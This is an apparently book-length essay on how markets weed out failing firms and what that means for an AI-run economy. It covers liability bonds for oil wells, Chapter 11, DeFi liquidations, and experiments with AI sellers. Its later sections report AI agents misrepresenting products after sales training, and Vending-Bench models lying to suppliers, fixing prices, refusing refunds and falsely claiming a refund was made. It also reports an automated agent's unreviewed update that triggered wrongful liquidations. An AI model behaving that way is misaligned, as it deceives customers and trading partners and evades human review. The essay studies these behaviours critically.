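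### The Texas insurance requirement

Texas introduced a requirement of this kind in 2001. More than 15 million Americans live within a mile of an oil or gas well, and many wells belong to small firms that run only a few, according to UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used Texas administrative data to compare how small and large producers responded to the requirement. The large producers serve as a comparison group because firms that could already pay for their damage had little reason to change.

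*Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, charts violations of water protection rules in the two years before and after the change. Small producers' violations fell noticeably, while large producers' hardly changed. Part of the improvement came from safer practices, but many small producers also produced less, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and it may have been doing more harm than good.

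The worst polluters' exit is what we would expect if they had relied on bankruptcy to avoid paying for damage, though something else could have affected small producers in 2001, such as a change in oil prices that hit them harder. Once the requirement made pollution a cost to these firms, they could no longer survive in the same market. In terms of the Price equation, the requirement made the covariance between firms' growth and their contributions to welfare more positive.

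This result may carry over to an AI-run economy better than the others, because it didn't depend on customers. Refiners who buy crude oil have no particular reason to care which wells pollute the groundwater. An insurance premium would raise the costs of an AI-run company in the same way, even if it sold only to machines. But people still had to decide that polluted water was a harm, pass the law and enforce it. If they lost their political influence along with their jobs, a later government might not keep such a law.

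The required coverage was also too small. In 2015, the money that Texas had required producers to put up covered only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the state had more than 12,000 orphaned wells, which are abandoned wells with no known or solvent owner, 37% more than a year earlier. One reason is that older wells pass to smaller and smaller companies, some of which go out of business without plugging them. These figures are consistent with Boomhower's findings, since a requirement can improve behavior and still leave most cleanup costs unpaid.

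### Firms that regulators don't dare to close

Some firms owe so much for cleanup that regulators may prefer to keep them in business. For *Too Liable To Regulate*, Macey, Baer and Drall (2026) collected twenty years of data on most American onshore gas wells and coal mines, along with the laws on cleaning them up. They argue that regulators tend to stop making demands of a company when those demands would push it into liquidation and leave taxpayers to pay for the cleanup.

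Macey and colleagues' main example is Diversified Energy, which owned about 68,000 oil and gas wells, more than the next five producers combined. Its average well produced less than 1% as much as the average well of the 25 largest producers, and about a third of its wells, some 23,000, produced no gas from 2021 through 2023. They estimate that plugging all its wells would cost between $3.3 billion and $3.8 billion, more than three times its 2023 revenue. In 2021, Pennsylvania's regulator agreed that the company would plug fifty abandoned wells a year. They calculate that plugging its existing wells in the state would take about 740 years at that rate.

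The estimate comes to roughly $50,000 per well, which gives the company a strong reason to keep wells running. In most states, a well counts as idle only after twelve months without production, so producing even a little gas postpones the cost of plugging it. At 5% interest, each year's delay is worth $2,500, so even a company that meant to pay eventually would rather lose $1,000 a year on a well than plug it now. Smaller firms face the same choice. *Low-producing oil wells cause headaches for Texas landowners* (2026) reports that CORE Petro told The Texas Tribune it was struggling to break even, let alone pay to plug its wells. A landowner says five of them should be shut down, while the company says all its wells comply with the rules.

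A company that can't make money usually leaves the market, but here the cost of leaving keeps it in business, and its old wells go on leaking methane. Healthy companies can also shed their own cleanup obligations by selling wells to it. About a quarter of Diversified's wells came from major producers, including Chevron and EQT. Once a well is sold, the seller is no longer formally responsible for the cleanup, even though it could have paid for it. Some landowners have sued, alleging that EQT knew Diversified couldn't afford to plug the wells it bought.

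Insurance doesn't solve the problem if the insurer can't pay either. As coal declined, stronger insurers left the business and Indemnity National took their place. Its premiums grew from $2.9 million in 2013 to $105 million in 2023, and it now backs about 70% of coal cleanup bonds in West Virginia. Of the 472 mines it covered in 2022, only 49 produced more than trivial amounts of coal. When a large mine operator laid off its workers in 2020, state officials chose not to claim on the operator's bonds because they thought a claim would probably bankrupt Indemnity National. An insurer of AI-run companies could face the same problem if many of its customers used the same AI model and made the same costly mistake.

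The evidence for this motive is stronger in West Virginia, where officials gave it as their reason, than in Pennsylvania, where Macey and colleagues offer it as one possible explanation. A regulator might also be lenient because it has too few inspectors or because politicians support the industry.

Macey and colleagues think that only full-cost bonding would work reliably. Before a company drilled or mined, it would have to set aside enough cash or similar assets to pay for the whole cleanup. If the company later failed, the regulator wouldn't have to compete with other creditors for the money, so it could let the company close. Setting the bond amount is easier for a well, which costs about $50,000 to plug, than for an AI-run company that could cause many kinds of harm. Somebody would have to estimate the largest harm in advance, and if the estimate was too low, the company would lack the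 assets to pay for the rest.

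## Bankruptcy decided by courts and liquidation carried out by software

Money set aside in advance makes a company's failure cheaper for everyone else, but somebody still has to decide whether the company closes. In American bankruptcy courts, managers, creditors and judges take part in that decision. Some blockchain lenders have replaced most of this process with software that lets buyers take a borrower's assets once their value falls below a set level.

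### The decisions in a Chapter 11 case

Suppose a chain of 20 bakeries owes $5 million, loses money at eight of its shops and wants to reorganize under Chapter 11. The table lists the main decisions in its case.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| File for bankruptcy, and under which chapter | Managers, occasionally creditors | Whether the chain has a future |
| Borrow new money or pay urgent old bills | Managers propose, the judge approves | Whether the chain could manage without the loan or the supplier |
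| Keep or cancel each shop's lease | Managers | Which shops can make a profit |
| Replace the managers with a trustee | Judge | Whether the managers are dishonest or incompetent |
| Switch to a Chapter 7 liquidation | A creditor or official asks, the judge decides | Whether creditors would get more if the chain closed |
| Sell the chain or some of its shops | Managers, with the judge's approval | Whether the price is good enough |
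| Accept the reorganization plan | Creditors, by vote | Whether the plan is better for them than liquidation |
| Confirm the plan | Judge | Whether the plan is lawful and likely to work |

Managers start nearly all bankruptcy cases, as Bernstein, Colonnelli and Iverson (2019) explain in *Asset Allocation in Bankruptcy*. A large company may file where it is incorporated, where it has its headquarters or where it does most of its business. The court then assigns the case to one of its judges at random, which is the only step that doesn't require anyone to make a decision.

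The managers usually stay in charge, but U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11* notes that they need the court's approval to borrow. They also need its approval to pay any bill from before the bankruptcy, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If the flour mill refuses to deliver until the chain pays last month's bill, the judge may have to decide how much the chain needs that mill. A trustee may take over if the managers act in bad faith or mismanage the company, according to another law firm, Bradley (2021). A separate official, the U.S. Trustee, monitors the case and appoints committees to represent the creditors (*What is Chapter 11?*).

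The ruling that matters most for the chain's survival often comes about four months into the case, when a creditor or an official asks the judge to switch it to Chapter 7. About 40% of the Chapter 11 cases that Bernstein and colleagues studied were switched. If the case stays in Chapter 11, the managers write a plan that says which shops will stay open and what each creditor will get. The plan needs a two-thirds majority of the creditors, who rarely reject it because the managers negotiate with them beforehand. The managers can also avoid this vote by selling the company in a "363 sale", named after a section of the bankruptcy code.

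### How much depends on the judge

Some judges switch far more cases to liquidation than others, although they all apply the same law. Bernstein and colleagues used these differences to measure the effects of liquidation. Suppose one judge liquidates 30% of companies and another at the same court liquidates 50%. Because the court assigns cases at random, both judges get similar companies, so about 20 in every 100 would be liquidated by the second judge but not by the first. Comparing the two judges' cases shows how liquidation affects the companies whose outcome depends on which judge they get.

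The study covered 28,000 bankrupt companies with 129,000 places of business and tracked who used each building afterwards. Liquidation made a building 17.4% less likely to be in use five years later. It made no difference to occupancy where many local businesses could use such a building, but made occupancy over 30% less likely where few could. So the first section's example of a second baker taking over a failed bakery's oven and premises is realistic in a city but less so in a small town.

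Bernstein and colleagues found no sign that liquidation put more buildings to use, even in places with many potential tenants, where it should have done so if judges had been keeping hopeless companies alive. An empty shop isn't always a waste, since a similar one might open next door, but the gap in use was about the same size in areas where few buildings stood empty. They didn't measure what the buildings' users contributed to anyone's welfare.

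The method works only if judges are assigned randomly. The Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2022) describes legal scholars' argument that some companies influence which judge they get. It also cites a survey of all American bankruptcy courts in which only one court reported assigning cases non-randomly.

*Do the right firms survive bankruptcy?* (Antill, 2022) used the same kind of random assignment to estimate what creditors would have recovered if courts had made different decisions. Antill found that companies were often liquidated when reorganization would have paid creditors more, which cost creditors billions of dollars a year. In a 2019 summary of an earlier version, he reported that very few of the large companies he studied had survived when they should have closed. The harmful liquidations were concentrated in cases with 363 sales, possibly because managers sell a company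 too readily to please its senior lenders or to get a job with the buyer.

Antill also calculated that creditors would have recovered much more on average if each court had employed a statistician to recommend liquidation or reorganization using data from the start of the case. This is good evidence that software could make the central decision in a bankruptcy better than people do, if the standard is how much creditors get back. But the statistician's model is still a form of judgment, because it forecasts what a company will be worth, and somebody has to choose the standard. If the standard also included the bakers' jobs, the statistician might recommend keeping more shops open.

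*Bankruptcy Resolution* (Gupta, 2024) proposes a model that predicts which companies will emerge from bankruptcy, partly to guide courts. A court that followed such predictions could repeat the habits of earlier judges, because their decisions helped determine which companies in the data emerged.

Those habits may include favoritism. *Bankruptcy as Filtering Failure* examined large public companies that went bankrupt between 1981 and 2010 and found that judges were more likely to reorganize companies that had more employees and operated nearby. The companies that emerged didn't catch up with their competitors. A company can lag behind its competitors and still be worth more to its creditors open than closed, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Antill, who found too many liquidations. Favoring large local employers is a bias by the creditors' standard, but it gives workers some protection.

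### Governments that prevent failure

Some companies never reach bankruptcy court because a government covers their losses. Around 1980, the Hungarian economist János Kornai described this problem in his country's state-owned enterprises. A company has a hard budget constraint if it must cover its costs from its own income, and a soft budget constraint if it can expect someone else to make up the difference with subsidies, tax relief or loans it won't have to repay. Managers who expect a rescue have less reason to cut costs and more reason to befriend officials.

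A soft budget constraint weakens selection because it makes a firm's growth depend less on its profit. Suppose one bakery earns $20,000 a year, another loses $20,000, and the state takes the first bakery's profit to cover the second's loss. Both end the year with the money they started with, so neither can outgrow the other.

Each rescue can make sense on its own even if a policy of rescues does harm, as the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in a 1995 model of lending. Suppose a government has put $100 million into a car plant that is still losing money. It can sell the plant now for $30 million, or spend another $50 million and then sell it for $90 million. The second option nets $40 million, so the government keeps paying, although the plant will have cost $150 million and brought in only $90 million. If the government could have committed in advance to refuse more money,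 the plant's managers might never have asked for the first $100 million. Once that money was gone, an AI system advising the government would also recommend spending the extra $50 million.

The American government overrode market exit in this way for General Motors. In December 2008, after a rescue bill failed in the Senate, President George W. Bush lent GM and Chrysler money from a fund Congress had created for the financial crisis. GM filed for Chapter 11 in June 2009 and sold its best assets, through a 363 sale, to a new company mostly owned by the U.S. Treasury. The Treasury put about $49.5 billion into GM and got back about $39 billion. Supporters argued that private lenders could not have financed a reorganization of that size during the crisis, and that a liquidation would have eliminated a great many jobs at GM and its suppliers. An AI-run car maker with no employees would have a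 weaker claim to such help, but a government might still rescue it if enough other companies depended on it.

### Loans without a judge

A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can apply a fixed rule to every borrower. This solves the problem of commitment, at least until people change the program. Many smart contracts make loans, mostly on the Ethereum blockchain, whose currency is ether. They generally require collateral worth more than the loan instead of checking who the borrower is, so an AI system could borrow on the same terms as a person.

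Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations*, give an example of how such a loan fails. ("DeFi" is short for decentralized finance.) A borrower deposits 3 ether at a price of $3,500 each, so her collateral is worth $10,500. The liquidation threshold is 80%, which means that her debt may not exceed 80% of the collateral's value. She borrows the maximum, $8,400. The program keeps track of her loan's health factor:

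health factor = value of collateral × liquidation threshold / debt

The health factor starts at exactly 1. The program gets the price of ether from a price feed, also called an oracle. If the feed shows that ether has dropped to $3,300, the collateral is worth $9,900 and the health factor falls to about 0.94. Anyone may now liquidate part of the loan. In this example, a liquidator may repay up to half of the debt and receive collateral worth 10% more than the repayment. The liquidator repays $4,200, half of the debt, and takes $4,620 of ether for a profit of $420. The borrower is left with $5,280 of collateral and $4,200 of debt, and the health factor is back above 1.

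The borrower pays the liquidator's bonus, and the rule often lets him take more than necessary. If ether had fallen only to $3,450, a repayment of $1,000 would have restored the loan and cost her $100, but the liquidator could still have repaid $4,200 and cost her $420. If ether had instead fallen to $2,700 before anyone acted, the collateral would have been worth $8,100, less than the debt. Liquidators who insisted on their 10% bonus would have repaid only about $7,364 in exchange for all the collateral, leaving the lenders about $1,036 short.

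An auction can cost the borrower less. MakerDAO, one of the largest lending systems, used two-phase auctions. If the same loan went to auction with ether at $3,300, bidders would first compete to repay more of the $8,400 in exchange for all 3 ether. Once someone offered the full amount, they would compete to accept less ether for it. If the winner accepted 2.6 ether, worth $8,580, he would make $180 and the borrower would get back 0.4 ether, worth $1,320. But this result depends on competition, because a lone bidder could take all the ether for almost nothing.

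Qin and colleagues counted all 28,138 liquidations in the two years to April 2021 on four systems that made up over 85% of Ethereum's lending market. Liquidators took $807 million of collateral and made $64 million. MakerDAO's auctions lasted about two hours on average. *Financial Costs of Judicial Inexperience* found that Chapter 11 cases in American courts take much longer, 16.5 months on average, and that experienced judges finish them sooner.

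Some loans were too small to liquidate profitably. On Compound, one of the four systems, Qin and colleagues found 350 failing loans whose liquidation bonus wouldn't have covered a $100 transaction fee. For a similar reason, small firms rarely go through formal bankruptcy.

Software can handle these loans because they are much simpler than a company's debts. The program only has to check what the collateral would sell for now, not judge whether a business might recover. It also doesn't lend against a good reputation or next year's sales. The failed bakery in the first section owed $60,000 and had assets worth $36,000. With a threshold of 80%, those assets would support a debt of at most $28,800, and only if they existed as tokens that the program could seize and sell. Automatic liquidation therefore avoids much of the judgment that bankruptcy requires by ruling out most of the lending that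 businesses rely on.

### The auctions without bidders

On March 12, 2020, as the pandemic spread, the price of ether collapsed. So many people tried to make transactions that the Ethereum network became slow and expensive. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) reports that about 1,200 borrowers' collateral became too small for their loans, which led to 4,447 auctions, but only about four liquidators were active. The one run by the Maker Foundation, which supported the system, had technical problems. Another ran out of Dai, the currency required for bids. The other two bid almost zero and won many auctions because nobody outbid them.

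There were 1,462 such auctions, with losses of $8.3 million, according to a study reported by ForkLog. Most of the lost collateral would have gone toward repaying debts anyway. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) reports that borrowers lost up to $2.5 million that working auctions might have returned to them. The system itself was left short by about 5.4 million Dai, each worth roughly a dollar.

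To cover this shortfall, the program followed its rules and created new MKR, the tokens that let their holders vote on how MakerDAO runs, and sold them for 5.3 million Dai at the existing holders' expense. Even these sales may have needed some help. The Block's *The Maker Foundation appears to be winning MKR auctions* (2020) reports that when the Foundation appeared to have won all of the first 33 auctions, it said it had been giving some bidders technical assistance. Meanwhile, MKR holders voted to change the auction rules and accept a new kind of collateral. The borrowers faced a hard budget constraint, but only because the people governing MakerDAO decided in September not to compensate them.

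*Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system* (Kjaeer, 2021) concluded that MakerDAO's liquidations worked well most of the time but struggled under stress. Bernstein and colleagues found a similar problem in thin markets. Software can offer collateral for sale within seconds, but it can't supply buyers with money. If every bidder in an economy were an AI-run company with the same bidding software, they might all run out of money or stop bidding at the same time.

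### Winners who pay for losers

A much larger wave of liquidations took place on October 10, 2025, after the American government announced tariffs on Chinese goods. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of cryptocurrency bets within 24 hours, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). The liquidations affected at least 1.6 million accounts, according to SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*.

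Many of the bets were perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow the price of a currency and have no end date. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 to bet $10,000 on a rise in the price of bitcoin. A fall of 10% would wipe out her money, so the exchange plans to close her position after a fall of 9%. If the price drops so fast that the exchange can only close the position after a 12% fall, she has lost $1,200, which is $200 more than she put up. The exchange first covers such shortfalls from an insurance fund. If the fund runs out, the exchange's software closes the positions of traders who bet correctly and uses some of their profits to cover the rest, which is called autodeleveraging.

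Hyperliquid, one of the exchanges, closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes, as Chitra (2025) describes in *Autodeleveraging*. He estimates that it took $45 million to $51.7 million more from profitable traders than it needed to. Clearing houses in traditional finance also share losses among their members, but people manage the process and the legal system settles disputes. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that crypto exchanges often can't recover money later, so they need a rule that works immediately.

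Chitra proves that no rule lets an exchange fully protect its own solvency, its future revenue and fairness to traders at the same time. Choosing a rule therefore means deciding in advance who should lose. The usual rule takes first from traders with the highest combination of profit and leverage (the size of their bets relative to their own money). This works against selection on profit, because traders who judged the market correctly pay for those who didn't.

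On Binance, the largest exchange, faulty prices added to the losses. Three tokens that traders used as collateral fell far below their normal value there. One of them, USDe, which should be worth $1, dropped below $0.66, The Block reports. The software had followed its rules, but people at Binance then decided that the results were wrong. The exchange paid about $283 million in compensation and two days later announced another $300 million for liquidated users and $100 million in cheap loans for institutions, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025). It also changed how it values such tokens, as Oramas (2025) reports in *Binance Pays $283M to Users After Temporary Depeg*.

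But automatic liquidation can also cope with a crash. On the same day, the lending system Aave handled about $180 million of liquidations and made a net profit of $1.5 million, according to Chaos Labs (2025), which managed Aave's risks at the time. Chaos Labs' *Aave Emerges Net Positive After Market Stress* reports that in one turbulent week in early 2026, liquidators on Aave seized $202 million of collateral and the only significant shortfall was about $30,000.

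### A faulty update and a rescue in 2026

In March 2026, Aave liquidated borrowers whose collateral had not lost value. The collateral was wstETH, a token whose value in ether slowly rises as it earns interest. To stop anyone from inflating the token's price, Aave's software limits how fast its value can grow from a reference value on a given date. An automated agent tried to raise the reference value to the token's value a week earlier, about 1.228 ether. A safety rule allowed an increase of at most 3% every three days, so the reference value rose only from 1.157 to 1.192. The date had no such limit and was moved to a week earlier as intended. The software therefore capped the token's value at about 1.194 ether, 2.85% below its true value.

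Liquidators took about $26 million of collateral from 34 accounts and gained about 499 ether, then worth roughly $1 million, according to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem*. Chaos Labs corrected the reference by hand and recommended compensating the borrowers, partly from Aave's treasury. The mistake was in the agent's first update, and a simulation would have caught it, according to the *Post-Mortem* by LlamaRisk, another of Aave's risk advisers. LlamaRisk couldn't inspect the agent's code in advance and asked for the power to check such updates. According to Rekt's *Aave*, the update took effect one block after the agent proposed it, which left people no time to object.

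A month later, Aave's software failed to liquidate a loan that nobody intended to repay. *The Butterfly Effect Comes to DeFi* (Cipolaro, 2026) describes how North Korean hackers stole tokens worth $292 million from a system called Kelp DAO, deposited most of them on Aave and borrowed about $190 million of ether against them. Other depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Liquidators would normally have repaid the hackers' debt and received collateral they could sell, but every lending pool they needed was already empty, so they would have received only claims they couldn't cash. Interest rates on existing loans of dollar-linked currencies rose from about 3.5% to 14%, even for borrowers who had nothing to do with the stolen tokens.

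This loan was possible because Aave's token holders, hoping to attract business, had voted in January to let users borrow $93 of ether against every $100 of Kelp's tokens. Some competing lenders allowed only $72 or $75. According to Cipolaro, nobody had assessed the security of the system that moved Kelp's tokens between blockchains.

People also organized the rescue. Aave's founder and allied companies set up a fund called DeFi United, and token holders were asked to vote on liquidating the hackers' position, according to a post under LlamaRisk's *rsETH Incident Report* (2026). The fund's commitments reached about $300 million, and by May 26 the tokens were fully backed again, according to Binance. Bloomberg's *DeFi Rescue Hurts Anti-Wall Street Pitch After $10 Billion Run* (2026) mentions concerns about moral hazard, the temptation to take more risk when others will bear the losses. This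 is the problem Kornai described, but without a government, because lenders who expect another rescue have less reason to check the collateral they accept.

### Which parts could run without people

Automatic liquidation removes most of the delay. It also prevents favoritism toward individual borrowers, because the program applies the same threshold to everyone. But whoever writes the rules can still favor a group. Cipolaro says that a small number of token holders effectively control Aave, and they choose which collateral it accepts and on what terms. A creditor in court can object to a biased ruling in her own case, but a borrower on Aave who dislikes a threshold can only leave or try to win a vote.

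| Part of bankruptcy | Could software do it? | What somebody must settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a debtor has failed | Yes, if it has reliable records of debts and assets | Which records and prices to trust |
| Selling the assets | Yes, if they are standard and have many buyers | What happens if nobody bids |
| Dividing the money | Yes, if nobody disputes the claims | Who gets paid first |
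| Choosing between closure and reorganization | Perhaps, with a good forecast | Whose losses count |
| Covering a shortfall | Yes, up to the limits of a fund | Whether to rescue anyone beyond that |

AI systems could also settle the questions in the last column. The agent behind Aave's faulty update already had the authority to change a price limit, and future agents might choose thresholds, approve collateral and vote on rescues. Bankruptcy could then continue without people, perhaps with fewer mistakes as creditors judge them. A fixed rule like Aave's wouldn't be enough for companies with complicated assets and disputed debts, which would need AI that can do a judge's work.

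But people's interests would count only if the rules gave them weight. Suppose the eight unprofitable shops in the bakery chain are the last ones in eight small towns. Neither a liquidation threshold nor a forecast of what creditors will recover includes the loss to those towns. Under today's rules a judge can't do much about that loss, but the residents can ask their representatives to change the law or pay to keep a shop open. If AI-run companies wrote the rules for each other, the residents would have nobody to ask for help.

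## Experiments with competing AI producers and AI-managed firms

Most insolvent companies got into trouble because buyers preferred a competitor. Researchers have studied this competition for buyers in experiments where AI systems act as designers, salespeople, shopkeepers and freelancers. The experiments show what buyers choose and what AI sellers do to win them over. In most of the experiments, however, the buyers are software, and sellers that lose rarely have to leave the market.

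### Human customers and human designers

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment that set up a small market for computer games with human buyers. The experiment consisted of three studies with 1,025 Americans in total.

In the first study, 296 people designed three games each. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as a version of Pong, and had three rounds of messages to ask an AI coding agent for changes. They could test the game between rounds. For the competing games, the researchers asked a language model to redesign the same plain game and passed its single reply to the same coding agent. The AI working alone couldn't test or revise its games. Both sides used AI to write the code, so the experiment tests whether a person's ideas add anything, not whether people can beat AI unaided.

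The participants then became customers. After trying a game, each stated the most she would pay, up to $1, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain original. A computer drew a random price, and she paid that price only if it was below her maximum. Her answer affected whether she bought the game but not the price, so she had no reason to lie. The designer received the stated maximum as a bonus.

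On average, customers would pay 47 cents for a game designed by AI alone and 37 cents for one designed by a person. In the second study, 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, made games in the same way. In the third, 549 new customers judged games by the amateurs, the professionals and the AI. They liked the professionals' games better than the amateurs' but valued the AI's games most and rated them as more fun, creative and polished. Before they saw the AI's ideas, however, amateurs had predicted that their own games would earn 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had predicted 17 cents more.

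Conlon and Schwardmann also told some customers, chosen at random, who had designed each game. Customers who didn't know valued the AI's games 6.8 cents more than the human ones, and those who did know valued them 6.0 cents more. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Whether customers knew that their money would go to the human designer made no difference.

In Imas and colleagues' model, customers could keep human companies in business by paying extra for human work. The customers here did not pay extra. Based on their choices, a studio with human designers would bring in about a fifth less revenue per game than a studio without them and would also have to pay its designers, so by the customers' standard, closing it would correct an error.

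The loss would fall on the designers. About 81% were at least moderately proud of their games, and 88% at least moderately enjoyed the work. At the start, they would have paid 41 cents on average to do the task rather than skip it, although that includes the bonus they hoped to earn. A human-designed game would have been as good a deal for customers as an AI-designed one if it cost 10 cents less. Designers who enjoy their work can accept lower pay, but those who live on that pay can't accept less than they need to live.

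The experiment covers only purchases that cost less than a dollar and provide about a minute of play. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the results may not extend to markets with superstars, such as music, or to customers who know the producer personally. Someone who has bought bread from the same baker for years might pay more to keep him in business.

### Training AI to make sales

The customers for these games tried them first, but customers often have to rely on what the seller tells them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens to an AI salesperson that learns from its sales.

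El and Zou used two small language models, Qwen and Llama, and descriptions of 1,024 electronic products from Amazon. A model wrote two sales pitches for each product. Twenty simulated customers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini but with different personalities, then chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the winning pitches. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

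Afterwards, the trained and untrained models competed to sell 1,024 other products. A separate AI model compared each pitch with the product description and flagged misrepresentations. In one example, the untrained model advertised a watch case without mentioning its material. After training with comments, the model praised the case's soft silicone, although silicone did not appear in the description.

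| Model and training | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before training | Misrepresentation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

Misrepresentation became more common in all four cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The table doesn't show that lying increased sales, because misrepresentation rose most in Qwen, whose sales hardly grew, and least in the version of Llama that gained the most sales. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training.

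El and Zou repeated the experiment with campaign statements for simulated voters and news posts for simulated social media users. After training with comments, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Both models' posts became more popular. Training models to please an audience usually, but not always, made them less truthful.

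In 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), human participants also said that the trained Llama's description would make them more likely to buy the product than the untrained model's would. They never received a product, so they couldn't find out whether the description was true.

### The difference between selection and training

In this experiment, the losing pitches disappeared, but no seller went out of business. The same model kept selling and changed its behavior. In terms of the Price equation, this is change within firms rather than in the mix of firms.

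Changes in market share and changes in the shops' models can have very different effects. Suppose half of all shops use the Llama model trained with comments, which misrepresents 2.60% of products, and the other half use the untrained one, which misrepresents 2.28%. If no shop changes its model and each group's market share comes to match the share of comparisons it wins, the trained half grows to 55.9% of the market. The average rate of misrepresentation rises only slightly, from 2.44% to 2.46%. If every shop trains its model, the average rises to 2.60% at once. The shops then gain nothing from the training, because their rivals have become equally persuasive. No shop goes bankrupt, and customers see more false claims.

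The remedy also depends on whether only some sellers are deceptive. If a few are growing at the expense of honest ones, a court can fine or close them, and the honest sellers can take over their customers. Closing one seller doesn't help if they have all learned to deceive. The law would then have to change what sellers learn, for example by making false claims cost more than they bring in.

### A vending machine without customers

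Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, created the best-known experiment in which AI runs a whole business. The original version, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), put AI models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The AI starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2 to operate the machine. It emails wholesalers to order products, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. If it can't pay the fee for ten days in a row, the run ends early.

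A formula determines drink sales in place of human customers. For each product, another AI model sets a reference price, normal daily sales and how sensitive sales are to price. Suppose the reference price is $2, normal sales are 10 a day, and each 1% increase in price reduces sales by 1.5%. If the AI charges $2.40, or 20% more, it sells 7 a day. The program also adjusts sales for the weekday, season, weather and variety of products, and adds some random variation.

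In early 2025, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. One human volunteer reached $844 in a single attempt. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the program kept charging the $2 fee, Claude tried to contact the FBI.

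Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a newer version that lasts a simulated year and scores AIs only on their final bank balance. Suppliers may cheat, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times as much.

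The rule for ending a run is a mild form of bankruptcy. An AI that sold nothing could pay the fee for 250 days from its initial $500. It could fail sooner only by wasting money, for example on products nobody buys. When a run ends, no creditors divide what is left, and no rival takes over the location.

The score also excludes the fees for running the AI. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fees of $810 per simulated year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Sol averaged $14,428, which was $1,087 less than Astra, but subtracting the fees reduces the gap to $381. A real company would have to pay these fees, and they would affect how fast it could grow.

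### Price-fixing and refused refunds

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, several AI agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each gets its own score. TechCrunch, as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), described a game in which three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, which made it the cheapest seller.

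Breaking the agreement was dishonest toward its rivals but good for customers, who would have paid more if all three had kept their word. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, and this too was dishonest toward rivals but good for customers. It had recognized that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, but later moved toward similar arrangements. It treated customers worse on refunds, paying only $8.54 across six Arena games.

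In September 2026, Andon Labs compared the conduct of three new models with that of earlier ones. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made up the number on purpose. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices.

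| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing about thirty times |

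If misconduct produced the earnings, we would expect the worst-behaved models to earn the most, and some comparisons between Claude models fit this pattern. Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,018 partly by telling a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Opus 5.5 stopped fixing prices and earned less than Opus 5.

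But the model with the most money never lied. The models also differ in how well they negotiate and how consistently they work, so the ranking can't show how much dishonesty helps. A better test would compare the same model with and without an effective ban on lying.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) attributes this kind of misconduct to training that rewards it. If that is right, the misconduct mostly originates before the AI starts running a shop, so closing unprofitable shops would do little to reduce it.

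### Falling bids among AI workers

AI agents might also sell their labor, possibly to other AI agents. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) studies this in AI-Work, a simulated freelance market first released in December 2025. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains one of its skills. Agents that do good work build a reputation.

The clients are a fixed rule, which in the main version scores each bid as follows:

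score = reputation^0.6 / (bid / budget)^0.4

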